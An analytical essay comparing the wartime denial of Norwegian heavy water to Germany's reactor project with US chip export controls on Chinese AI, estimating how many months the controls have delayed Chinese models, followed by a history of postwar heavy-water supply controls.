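Popp and de Klerk count 22 German reactor experiments. The last one came closest to success. Air raids had driven Heisenberg's institute out of Berlin, and his group set up its reactor in a rented beer cellar in Haigerloch, a small town in south-western Germany. They hung 664 uranium cubes, each five centimetres across, on 78 aluminium chains inside a magnesium cylinder. A 40-centimetre layer of graphite surrounded the cylinder to reflect escaping neutrons back.

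In April 1945 the German physicists placed a neutron source in the centre of their reactor and poured in the heavy water a little at a time, watching whether the neutrons multiplied. They used all the heavy water they had, about 1,400 litres (1.5 tons), but the chain reaction still could not sustain itself.

A reactor can sustain a chain reaction only if k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the previous one, reaches 1. In *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945*, Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues (2025) simulated large numbers of neutrons moving through a model of the B8 reactor and got a k of 0.952. Park, Zhao and colleagues got 0.938 in *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, using a different program and slightly different materials.

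Older accounts give k as 0.85. That number comes from a multiplication factor of 6.7, which Heisenberg and his colleague Karl Wirtz reported after the war. If each neutron from the source starts a chain of 6.7 neutrons on average, then 1/(1 − k) is 6.7 and k is 0.85. Wiesenmüller and colleagues cannot explain why their own result is so much higher. Park and colleagues explain that Heisenberg's 6.7 was a ratio between neutron counts at two places, so it should never have gone into that equation. Their explanation is convincing because their model reproduces another of Heisenberg's figures almost exactly.

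With a k of 0.94 or 0.95, the reactor was still far too small to go critical. In an infinitely large reactor of the same design, according to Park and colleagues, each generation of neutrons would have been about 1.12 times the size of the one before. The real reactor lost 16 per cent of its neutrons to its surroundings, and to go critical it had to lose no more than about 10 per cent. That required a much larger core and much more heavy water.

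| | Heavy water (litres) | Uranium cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Used at Haigerloch | 1,400 | 664 |
| Needed, according to Heisenberg after the war | 2,100 | A few more than 664 |
| Needed, according to Wiesenmüller and colleagues | 3,162, perfectly pure | 430 |
| Needed, according to Park and colleagues | 3,390, at 96.8% purity | 1,500 |
| Germany's entire supply, according to Park and colleagues | 2,643, at 96.8% purity | Enough metal for 2,374 |

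The two modern estimates nearly agree on how much heavy water was needed but differ widely on uranium, probably in large part because they assume different levels of heavy-water purity. Ordinary water absorbs neutrons, so a reactor with contaminated heavy water needs more uranium to compensate. American chemists tested samples from Haigerloch in 1947 and found them 96.8 per cent pure, so the assumption of perfect purity is too generous. When Wiesenmüller and colleagues allowed for 5 per cent ordinary water and enlarged the original design, 1,344 uranium cubes brought k only to 0.998, just below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining reaction.

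Both estimates contradict Heisenberg, who wrote after the war that a little more uranium, or a core almost 50 per cent larger, would probably have been enough. Widening the core to the radius he suggested would have raised k only to about 0.98. In the simulation by Wiesenmüller and colleagues, enriching the uranium from 0.7 to 1 per cent uranium-235 made the reactor critical with the heavy water it had, but Germany had no plant that could enrich that much uranium.

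### Whether the attacks prevented a reactor

Kurt Diebner, who ran the army's reactor experiments at Gottow, near Berlin, blamed the attacks. In an interview after the war, he called the loss of Norwegian production "the main factor in our failure to achieve a self-sustaining atomic reactor". He said Germany's stock of heavy water hardly increased through the end of the war. Diebner had a reason to prefer this explanation, since the obvious alternative was bad management, for which he was partly responsible.

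Popp and de Klerk quote a different explanation from Wirtz, who thought Germany could have built a critical reactor if it had put all its uranium and heavy water into one experiment. The rival groups did divide their materials. *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor* (Park, 2022) gives the 1944 allocation as 664 uranium cubes to Heisenberg and 470 to Diebner, and Heisenberg took only about half the heavy water to Haigerloch.

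Modern figures support Diebner's view. Germany's combined supply would have included more than enough uranium, but Park and colleagues find that it would still have been about 750 litres short of heavy water. That is roughly 0.8 tons, or eight months of Vemork's output. The February 1943 sabotage deprived Germany of between half a ton and a ton, so it may account for the whole shortfall even without the later attacks.

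Heavy water was the final obstacle partly because the Germans had passed up other chances. In the spring of 1940 Paul Harteck wanted to use dry ice (frozen carbon dioxide) as a moderator, since carbon and oxygen absorb few neutrons and the cold makes fission more likely. A power reactor would have melted the ice, but a demonstration could run at almost no power. A chemical company lent him 15 tons of dry ice. According to Popp and de Klerk, recent calculations suggest that he would have needed between 12 and 20 tons of uranium oxide. Diebner and Heisenberg sent him 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed.

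A lack of raw uranium does not explain the shortcomings of the later experiments. After invading Belgium in May 1940, Germany took 370 tons of uranium oxide from a mining company's stocks there, but the reactor project used none of it. German industry produced only about five tons of uranium metal for the whole project, using ore from Czech mines.

Grimnes considers the heavy-water shortage one plausible cause of the failure, along with the project's low priority and the Allied bombing of Germany. The Nuclear Museum puts more weight on the lack of coordination and support. These explanations are compatible. Better coordination could have produced a bigger experiment, but without more heavy water that experiment would probably still have failed.

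Without the attacks, Vemork would have supplied enough heavy water for a small reactor during 1944. The rival German groups would then have had to pool it, build a larger vessel and finish the work while Berlin was being bombed. Germany could therefore have had a working reactor before it surrendered, but this was far from certain, and the attacks on Vemork removed nearly all of that chance.

Such a reactor could have had military uses without leading to a bomb. The Germans hoped that reactors might drive submarines, and Grimnes mentions the danger that Germany would spread radioactive material from a reactor as a poison. A reactor-driven submarine was a distant prospect because the Haigerloch reactor had no cooling system. Radioactive poison needed less engineering, but a reactor running at very low power would have produced little of it.

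### Whether the attacks delayed a bomb

The German army lost interest in a bomb before any Allied raid. In December 1941, with the war going badly, Erich Schumann, the head of the army's research department, called a meeting to discuss a demand that its weapons office concentrate on projects that would produce results within about nine months. The uranium project could not meet that deadline, and in 1942 the army handed coordination of the work back to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body, although Diebner continued his own experiments.

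Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met the scientists and several generals that June and concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war. In his memoirs, which Grimnes quotes, Speer dates the final decision to the autumn, after he asked the physicists again about their timetable and they told him not to count on anything for three or four years. The first British raid came only in November, so the attacks cannot have caused these decisions.

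The French loan is harder to rule out as an influence, because it came before the army's December meeting. With an extra 185 kilograms, Heisenberg might have shown the army a promising experiment by then. That would probably not have changed the outcome, since the army wanted results within months and a weapon would still have been years away.

The project's size also shows how little the government expected from it. Popp and de Klerk put its total cost at about 10 million Reichsmarks, or $2 million, a thousandth of what the United States spent. The project employed fewer than 100 people, none of them a German engineer with a university diploma. In 1941 the armed forces drafted ten of the younger staff at the physics institute in Berlin.

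Even a working reactor would have left Germany a long way from a plutonium bomb. A reactor producing one megawatt of heat makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms, which such a reactor would have needed more than 16 years to make. The Haigerloch reactor had no cooling system, so it could not have run at anything near a megawatt.

Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* makes the strongest claim for the raid, that the months Germany lost "may very well have prevented a German victory". That could be true only if Germany was months from a bomb, but by 1943 it had no bomb project.

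The claim would be more reasonable if Germany had made a serious effort from the start. Popp and de Klerk think that a larger project, begun early, might have produced a few plutonium bombs before the war ended, at a small fraction of the cost of Germany's rockets. Eugene Wigner, a leading physicist in the American project, feared that Germany could run a 100-megawatt reactor and finish six bombs by the end of 1942. But Germany could not have met that schedule with heavy water, because Vemork had probably delivered only a little over two tons by then, too little for even the smallest reactor.

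A Germany determined to build a bomb would not have relied on Vemork for long. It would have had strong reasons to pay for a heavy-water plant at home, search harder for pure graphite, or both. Attacking the Norwegian plant could badly hurt a project too small to afford an alternative, but such a project was very unlikely to produce a weapon anyway. The attacks would have mattered most to a larger project in the years before its other sources were ready.

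The most disputed question is why Germany never made that effort. Popp and de Klerk believe that Heisenberg and even the army's weapons office deliberately avoided successes that might have made Nazi leaders demand a bomb. They cite several missed opportunities, including Speer's offer to build cyclotrons, particle accelerators that could have made the first traces of plutonium for study. Heisenberg declined, saying his colleagues lacked experience with large ones. That was a poor excuse, since the German physicist Wolfgang Gentner had worked with cyclotrons in California and had got one running in occupied Paris.

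Low priority, rivalry and caution could have produced this striking pattern without a hidden plan. Much of the direct evidence for restraint comes from what Heisenberg and his friends said after the war, when they had good reason to present themselves as reluctant. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* credits the historian Mark Walker with showing that Heisenberg's claims should be treated more sceptically.

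The Haigerloch reactor also suggests that Heisenberg was trying to reach a chain reaction, at least by 1945. Popp and de Klerk argue that the designers of the German experiments cannot have meant them to go critical, because the experiments had no control rods, which absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. But Wiesenmüller and colleagues write that Heisenberg's design provided for cadmium rods, which the team could have inserted through the lid. Heisenberg also considered adding uranium to the graphite layer to make up for the missing heavy water.

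### What the attacks did for Allied fears

Allied leaders had to act without knowing most of this. In the introduction to the volume he edited, Olav Njølstad accepts that events in Norway did not critically affect the German effort, but calls the operations crucial to the Western powers. He says they helped remove the remaining uncertainty about Germany's ambitions and so ended the fear of a German bomb "for good".

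The first part of this judgement is easier to accept than the second. Destroying the only large source of heavy water ruled out the quickest route to a German reactor that the Allies knew about, which improved their security even if Germany was making little use of it. But the Allies were still afraid. Three months after the bombing ended production at Vemork, London ordered the ferry sunk. According to PBS, the Allied high command worried that even the uneven stocks on board could help Germany build a bomb. In November 1944, British intelligence still did not know for certain what the German work was for.

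The attacks may have made some of that uncertainty harder to resolve. German demands for more heavy water had been London's best evidence that the project was still active, and that evidence ended when the plant stopped. Vemork would have been idle whether Germany had abandoned the project or moved it to a hidden plant in Germany, so the Allies needed other evidence to tell which had happened.

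## How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

The Haigerloch reactor had about 40 per cent of the heavy water it needed, and Germany got neither power nor plutonium from it. A Chinese developer with 40 per cent of the accelerators it wants still gets a model, though a smaller or later one. It can also train the full model and turn customers away because it has too few chips to serve them. Denying chips therefore delays a programme and limits how many users it can serve, but rarely stops it.

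It is harder to observe a delay in Chinese AI than to observe that Germany's wartime reactor never ran. Researchers have to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, then estimate how much of that lag comes from a shortage of chips rather than other causes, such as less money or a later start. Nobody can check the estimate by observing how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

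### How a shortage of compute becomes a lag

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Suppose the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g every year, so that after t years it has fallen by a factor of g^t. A developer with one k-th of the leader's compute can match the leader's model once g^t equals k, which gives

t = ln k / ln g

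Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that g is about six. At that rate a tenfold shortage costs ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.3 years. The table gives the lag in months for other values:

| Shortage of compute (k) | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain | Tenfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 times | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 times | 25 | 15 | 12 |
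| 30 times | 37 | 23 | 18 |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the shortage, each extra month is harder for the denier to achieve than the last. With a sixfold yearly gain, cutting a rival's compute to a third causes a seven-month lag. To add another seven or eight months, the denier has to cut it to a ninth of the original amount.

The formula's most important assumption is that new methods reach both sides immediately. If the leader keeps its methods secret for six months, the lag grows by six months. Distillation shortens the lag, because it passes on some of the leader's results without the methods. The formula also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, which may not be true.

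The figure of 1.3 years also assumes that the weaker side's compute stays constant. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If the weaker side's supply grows by a factor of c each year, the lag becomes ln k / ln(gc). A tenfold shortage then causes a lag of 11 months if the supply doubles every year, and nine months if it grows as fast as the world's.

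### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and China's share had been falling. The figure counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, so it probably excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled, roughly a third of China's total. Including them would raise the share to 7 or 8 per cent.

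*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), which also cites Epoch AI, gives China about 15 per cent and the United States about 70. The two estimates probably count different things, so the difference between them does not measure how fast China's share has fallen. Tao also reports an official Chinese figure of 788 exaflops (788 billion billion operations a second) for June 2025. At the H100's speed, that is about 800,000 chips.

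ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* presents the largest recent estimates. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. They did not share their numbers until both had finished. The second analyst acknowledges a good deal of guesswork and thinks both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match, so their agreement only modestly supports the total.

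ChinaTalk converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. By this measure an H20 is worth about 0.15 of an H100, which understates its value for running finished models. Counting chips without this adjustment makes China look much stronger. CSIS projected 14.3 million accelerators in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. But 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s and similar models, which at the H20's speed would equal only about 285,000 H100s. Nvidia's H20 sales also nearly stopped during 2025, so many of those chips probably never arrived.

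American companies have meanwhile expanded their compute quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is over 60 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China.

### How many months Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long each leading Chinese model came after the first American model to reach the same score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. In December 2025, the best Chinese score was about 145 and the best American score about 154. The best American score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a nine-point gap equals between seven and eight months of American progress.

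The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning (CAISI, 2026). It assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results. V4 Pro's estimated ability was level with that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

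On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was level with models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them used questions that no developer could have trained on. V4 did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. It scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics competitions, close to OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, but only 44 per cent, against 78 for GPT-5.5, on a private test of translating software between programming languages. CAISI has an interest in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. Even so, its method left less room for choosing flattering tests than DeepSeek's did.

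Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a smaller lag on 70 narrow tests of cyber skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that UK AISI put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI placed V4 between GPT-5 and a model released in November 2025, fairly close to CAISI's result. The lag was longer on simulated attacks that take many steps.

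| Measured by | Models tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AISI, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber skills, 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek's tests, in CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 |

Epoch AI's four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, though Chinese companies make many of the best open models. The open models trailed by an average of eight points, or seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two figures are consistent if the frontier was moving faster than usual in early 2026. The gap in ability can therefore widen even when the lag in months stays the same.

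Reports that give the gap as a percentage are much less useful. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7 per cent gap from Stanford's AI Index in April. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9 per cent for May and 6 per cent for June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called 3 per cent the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure had been lower. These figures come from different scales, and a percentage gap also shrinks when both sides near full marks on an old test, even if one is still well ahead on harder work.

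The disagreement was sharpest over Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models at designing web pages and other visible parts of software, in tests by the evaluator Arena. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

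A week later the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps out of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes did not estimate K3's lag in months and tested only cyber skills, but their results clearly show that K3 had not caught up everywhere, so "erased" was too strong.

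By December a newer version, K3.1 Pro, had matched an earlier closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On a different index it still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points.

All these comparisons use released models, so they leave out whatever American or Chinese companies are still testing privately. A company that holds its models back for longer looks less advanced than it is.

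On most of this evidence, the lag is between four and eight months. That is shorter than the 11 to 15 months the simple formula gives if the United States has five to ten times as much compute as China. Part of the difference disappears if China's supply is growing, and part may come from comparing whole countries when only a few companies in each train leading models. Leakage and distillation could account for more of it.

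### What Chinese developers report

Demand for Kimi K3 outgrew Moonshot's compute within days of the model's release, so the company stopped accepting new subscribers on 20 July (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). This is good evidence of a chip shortage, since a young company has little reason to turn away paying customers. American companies also run short of compute after popular releases, so the pause alone does not show how much the controls contributed.

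The November 2026 rule on rented chips may cause a longer delay. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed people who say the company expects this to become a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. If compute sets the pace of its releases, doubling the gap would mean that at least half of the compute Moonshot uses for development is overseas. With a year between releases, its newest model would be three months older on average than it is now, and six months older just before each release.

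Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November, but it is already late. One person told the reporters that American safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three times as large. That would be another example of efficiency making up for scarce compute, but so far only Z.AI's own statement supports it.

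These forecasts and explanations come from people whose companies have something at stake. A developer can blame Washington for a delay that has ordinary technical causes, or play down a shortage to reassure investors. The Moonshot forecast is the more informative of the two accounts because it is specific enough to prove wrong. If the company loses its overseas chips and still releases a major model every six months, the chips mattered less than it thought.

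### How much compute a leading model takes

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He added that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to the recent growth in ability.

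According to an online discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee confirmed that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error. A commenter pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26. The figure is also weak evidence about other companies.

If an H100 sustains 40 per cent of its top speed, about 32,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in three months. That many chips would make up just over 1 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. A foreign data centre that stayed below the November rule's threshold, about 760 H100s, would need more than ten years to perform the same number of operations.

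The best Chinese models have used much less than 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per active weight per token, the main training of DeepSeek V4 took about 10^25, a tenth of Anthropic's figure. Epoch AI puts GPT-5, which V4 roughly equalled in CAISI's tests, at 6.6 × 10^25, but labels the estimate speculative. If it is right, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the compute. The simple formula gives a lag of 13 months for a shortage of that size, but V4 came only about eight months after GPT-5. DeepSeek may have improved its methods faster than sixfold a year, or learned from American models' answers. GPT-5 may also have taken less compute than Epoch AI estimates.

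### Whether the controls need more time

CSIS argues that critics are judging the controls too early. In the short run, China can combine stockpiled, smuggled and Chinese-made chips into clusters as large as the biggest American ones. By 2030, when a single leading model might take millions of chips, these sources would no longer be enough. On this view, the controls are meant to stop China from keeping up as competing requires more chips.

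China's falling share of compute supports this argument. If American compute grows 3.3-fold a year and China's only doubles, the shortage grows by a factor of 1.65 each year, and the simple formula predicts more than three additional months of lag annually. But the measured lag has not grown this way, and the British figures show it shrinking between 2025 and 2026. Chinese companies may have been using up older stocks, in which case the effect is still to come. That prediction is difficult to test, however, because it can always be postponed. CSIS would need to say how large a lag it expects and by when.

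Anthropic's figure weakens the original CSIS argument, which relied on the size of the largest training run. CSIS cited American clusters of about 100,000 GPUs and expected clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 to follow. Some leading models of 2026 evidently needed far fewer GPUs, at least for their own training. If that continues, improvised Chinese clusters could remain large enough to train such models for longer than CSIS thought.

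Experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect almost the reverse order. They think tighter controls restrict supply in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chipmaking. Both forecasts could be partly right. The controls could restrict supply in 2027 and 2028, have less effect as Chinese factories improve, and still leave China short of compute if demand grows faster than those factories' output.

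### Whether leakage has hidden the effect

We can learn little about the controls from a small lag if Chinese developers have trained on the chips the controls forbid. According to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the American government says that Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, and rented time on foreign clouds. If so, Kimi K3 is a poor example of what China can do without advanced American hardware.

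Anthropic's figure makes this explanation more plausible, because it implies that a modest leak of chips is enough to train a leading model. The 32,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations are less than a quarter of the middle estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024. Controls could block most of the supply and still leave one well-equipped company able to train such a model, though they would make it harder for a second and a third company to do so.

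Distillation may also have hidden the shortage. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which reports the findings, describes this partly as a way to offset the chip controls. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. The Reuters review is stronger evidence because it relies on Chinese organisations' own documents, whereas the committee is arguing for new penalties. Neither shows how many months distillation has saved.

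The next year should help to test this explanation. If Chinese companies were using rented chips to make up for a serious shortage, their models should arrive later or fall further behind as the November rule takes effect. But American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time, so a slowdown in 2027 would be evidence that leakage had mattered without showing whether rented chips or distillation mattered more.

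### Whether efficiency has made chips matter less

Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but argues that AI capability depends less and less on raw computing power. Its main example is DeepSeek. It also points out that a country can gain by spreading smaller, cheaper models through its economy, which requires fewer advanced chips than building the best model.

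Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 3, released in early 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, nearly 90 times as many as training DeepSeek's R1, yet the two models scored almost the same on Epoch's index. R1 was a reasoning model and that version of Grok 3 was not, so the comparison partly reflects a new method that xAI soon adopted too. It still shows that a good method can offset a large advantage in chips, at least for a few months.

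Running models has also become cheaper. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford estimate that the price of getting answers as good as those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable small American model on five of seven tests.

Kaplan's statement that algorithms have driven most recent progress supports Chatham House's argument, and it carries more weight because he is at Anthropic, whose chief executive is a prominent opponent of selling advanced chips to China. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by training models to test many ideas, and every trial uses chips. A country short of compute can adopt efficient methods that others publish, but it will find it harder to discover them first. The lag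 formula assumes that someone makes those discoveries.

### Experiments and service

If the final training run takes about 1 per cent of China's compute, the shortage probably does most of its damage outside that run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest for serving users. Epoch calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Very few Chinese companies have enough compute for even several, so most have to choose their experiments more carefully and can make fewer mistakes.

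This explanation best fits the evidence as a whole. It accounts for strong Chinese models appearing only months after American ones, and for Moonshot having to turn away subscribers to a model it had just successfully trained. Anthropic's figure supports it too, since a company whose final runs are fairly small must be using most of its chips for something else. Its weakness is that nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how they divide their compute. Publishing the weights also lets customers run a model on their own chips, so people can use a company's models more widely than its own chip shortage would suggest.

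Limits on running experiments and serving users can increase the lag, because a company that runs fewer experiments finds fewer improvements, and one with fewer paying users has less money for chips. Neither effect would be obvious in a comparison of two models released this year.

### How much of the lag the controls could explain

Nobody has a clean comparison of Chinese AI before and after the controls. Epoch AI's series, which shows an average lag of seven months, begins in 2023, after the October 2022 rule. Until October 2023, Chinese companies could still legally buy H800s, whose processors were as fast as the H100's, so the average includes a period when the controls had barely reduced the computing power China could buy.

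As a rough upper estimate, suppose the controls have left Chinese developers with a third of the compute they would otherwise have. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, that shortfall delays them by seven months if their compute supply is constant, and by four to five months if it grows 3.3 times a year. The controls could then explain between about half and nearly all of the eight-month lag CAISI reports. If they have only halved China's compute, the delay is three to five months. The effect on released models so far is therefore probably a matter of months, unless the controls have cut China's compute by much more than two-thirds.

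## How long earlier supply controls lasted

The American chip controls are four years old, and their defenders can still argue that most of the effect lies ahead. Several older controls have already ended. From the 1940s to the 1990s, the United States and its allies tried to keep heavy water, uranium, computers, machine tools and uranium centrifuges from the Soviet Union and other countries. Some of these efforts gained almost no time, while others may have helped keep a rival behind for decades.

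### The first Soviet and French reactors

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Yulii Khariton calculated that a reactor would need 15 tons of heavy water. In early 1943 the Soviet Union had two or three kilograms, according to Waltham. General Groves had restricted American exports, and a Soviet purchasing commission in the United States obtained one kilogram in late 1943 and another 100 grams in February 1945.

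Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, replaced heavy water with graphite, which Soviet industry already made. Fermi's graphite reactor had started in Chicago in December 1942, and Kurchatov was receiving reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied on the Allied bomb project, so Kurchatov probably knew that graphite would work. German physicists never learned this during the war. Kurchatov's graphite reactor, F-1, went critical on 25 December 1946.

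The Soviet Union got its heavy water later, with German help. After the war in Europe ended, the Soviet security police gathered German heavy-water experts at the Leuna chemical works to design a plant, and in October 1946 moved them to Moscow. By 1948 the Soviet Union was producing large quantities. One of the chemists taken to Moscow was Karl-Hermann Geib, whose sulphide process Germany had never used. He asked for asylum at the Canadian embassy there, but officials told him to come back the next day, and nobody saw him again.

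The first Soviet heavy-water reactor started in April 1949, only four months before the first Soviet atomic test, so it can hardly have supplied the plutonium. The shortage of heavy water helped lead the Soviet Union to build a graphite reactor first, but it probably did little to delay the bomb directly. It did worsen the shortage of uranium, because a graphite reactor, according to Bertrand Goldschmidt's chapter in Njølstad and colleagues, needs nearly ten times as much uranium as a heavy-water one. In 1940 the Soviet Union had no uranium mines, and Kurchatov had sent young colleagues to Leningrad's photographic shops to buy uranium nitrate.

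France had very little uranium but a good claim to heavy water. Jacques Allier, who had arranged the 1940 heavy-water loan, had kept a photograph of the agreement hidden through the occupation. In 1945 he used it to reopen negotiations with the Norwegian government. France wanted exclusive rights to Norway's output for ten years, but Norway agreed to sell only five tons, later raised to seven, and delivered the last of it by September 1948. The first French reactor, ZOE, went critical that December. It held about four tons of uranium oxide, half of a Belgian loan from 1939 that had been stored in a Moroccan phosphate mine during the occupation.

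Goldschmidt, who helped to lead the French programme, thought that without Norwegian heavy water its first reactor, ZOE, would have taken at least three more years. He was speaking at Rjukan and may have wanted to please his hosts, but the quantities support him. A graphite reactor would have needed ten times ZOE's four tons of uranium, as much as Fermi used in Chicago, and France found its own ore only in late 1948.

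The United States, Britain and Canada could have tried to prevent the sale by buying Norway's production in advance, as they were already doing with uranium. By then they had enough heavy water of their own, and they did not buy Norway's.

### Norway's later customers

Norway's early export policy mainly concerned the communist countries. Norway had secretly agreed with the United States to withhold nuclear goods from them, Olav Njølstad writes in his introduction to the same volume, but other countries could buy these goods. The Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, reports in *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water* that Norway had produced 440 to 450 tons of heavy water by 1987 and exported nearly all of it.

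The United States began selling heavy water for research reactors in 1955, barely a decade after rationing it to the Soviet Union by the kilogram. It charged $28 a pound, undercutting Norway, which had charged $95 the year before. The first American sale, of ten tons, went to India for a Canadian-built reactor that later made the plutonium for India's nuclear explosion of 1974.

In 1956 Norway still found buyers for its heavy water at $64 a pound, $36 more than the American price. American heavy water came with a right of inspection and Norwegian heavy water usually did not, so buyers were probably paying part of the difference to avoid inspection. Norway itself filled its reactor at Halden with the cheaper American heavy water and exported its own.

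Israel had to accept conditions to get heavy water. By the late 1950s a French partner was building it a reactor at Dimona and a plant to extract plutonium, but Israel could make heavy water only in laboratory quantities. Foreign Policy's *Heavy Water Cheaters* (1987) calls heavy water the one ingredient that Israel could not get without breaking its word. Norsk Hydro backed out of supplying it because it feared losing Arab customers for its fertiliser, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*. Another Norwegian company, Noratom, then bought back 20 tons that Norway had sold to Britain and resold them to Israel in 1959. Israel promised to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes and to allow inspections.

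Norway asked for an inspection only in 1987, after the Wisconsin Project had publicised the sale. By then Dimona had been running for 24 years. Israel refused, but in 1990 it agreed to return 10.5 tons, saying that operating losses accounted for the rest. Foreign Policy puts the normal loss from such a reactor at about 0.5 per cent a year. At that rate, about 18.4 tons would have remained of the original 20 tons and one more sent in 1970. Israel's figure implies annual losses five times as high.

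Sources disagree about how much heavy water Norway sold to France. The Wisconsin Project says 151 tons went into two French reactors that made tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons. Goldschmidt says Norway delivered about 100 tons to France in total between 1940 and 1970, but agrees that Norwegian heavy water helped to supply a group of reactors that included the tritium producers.

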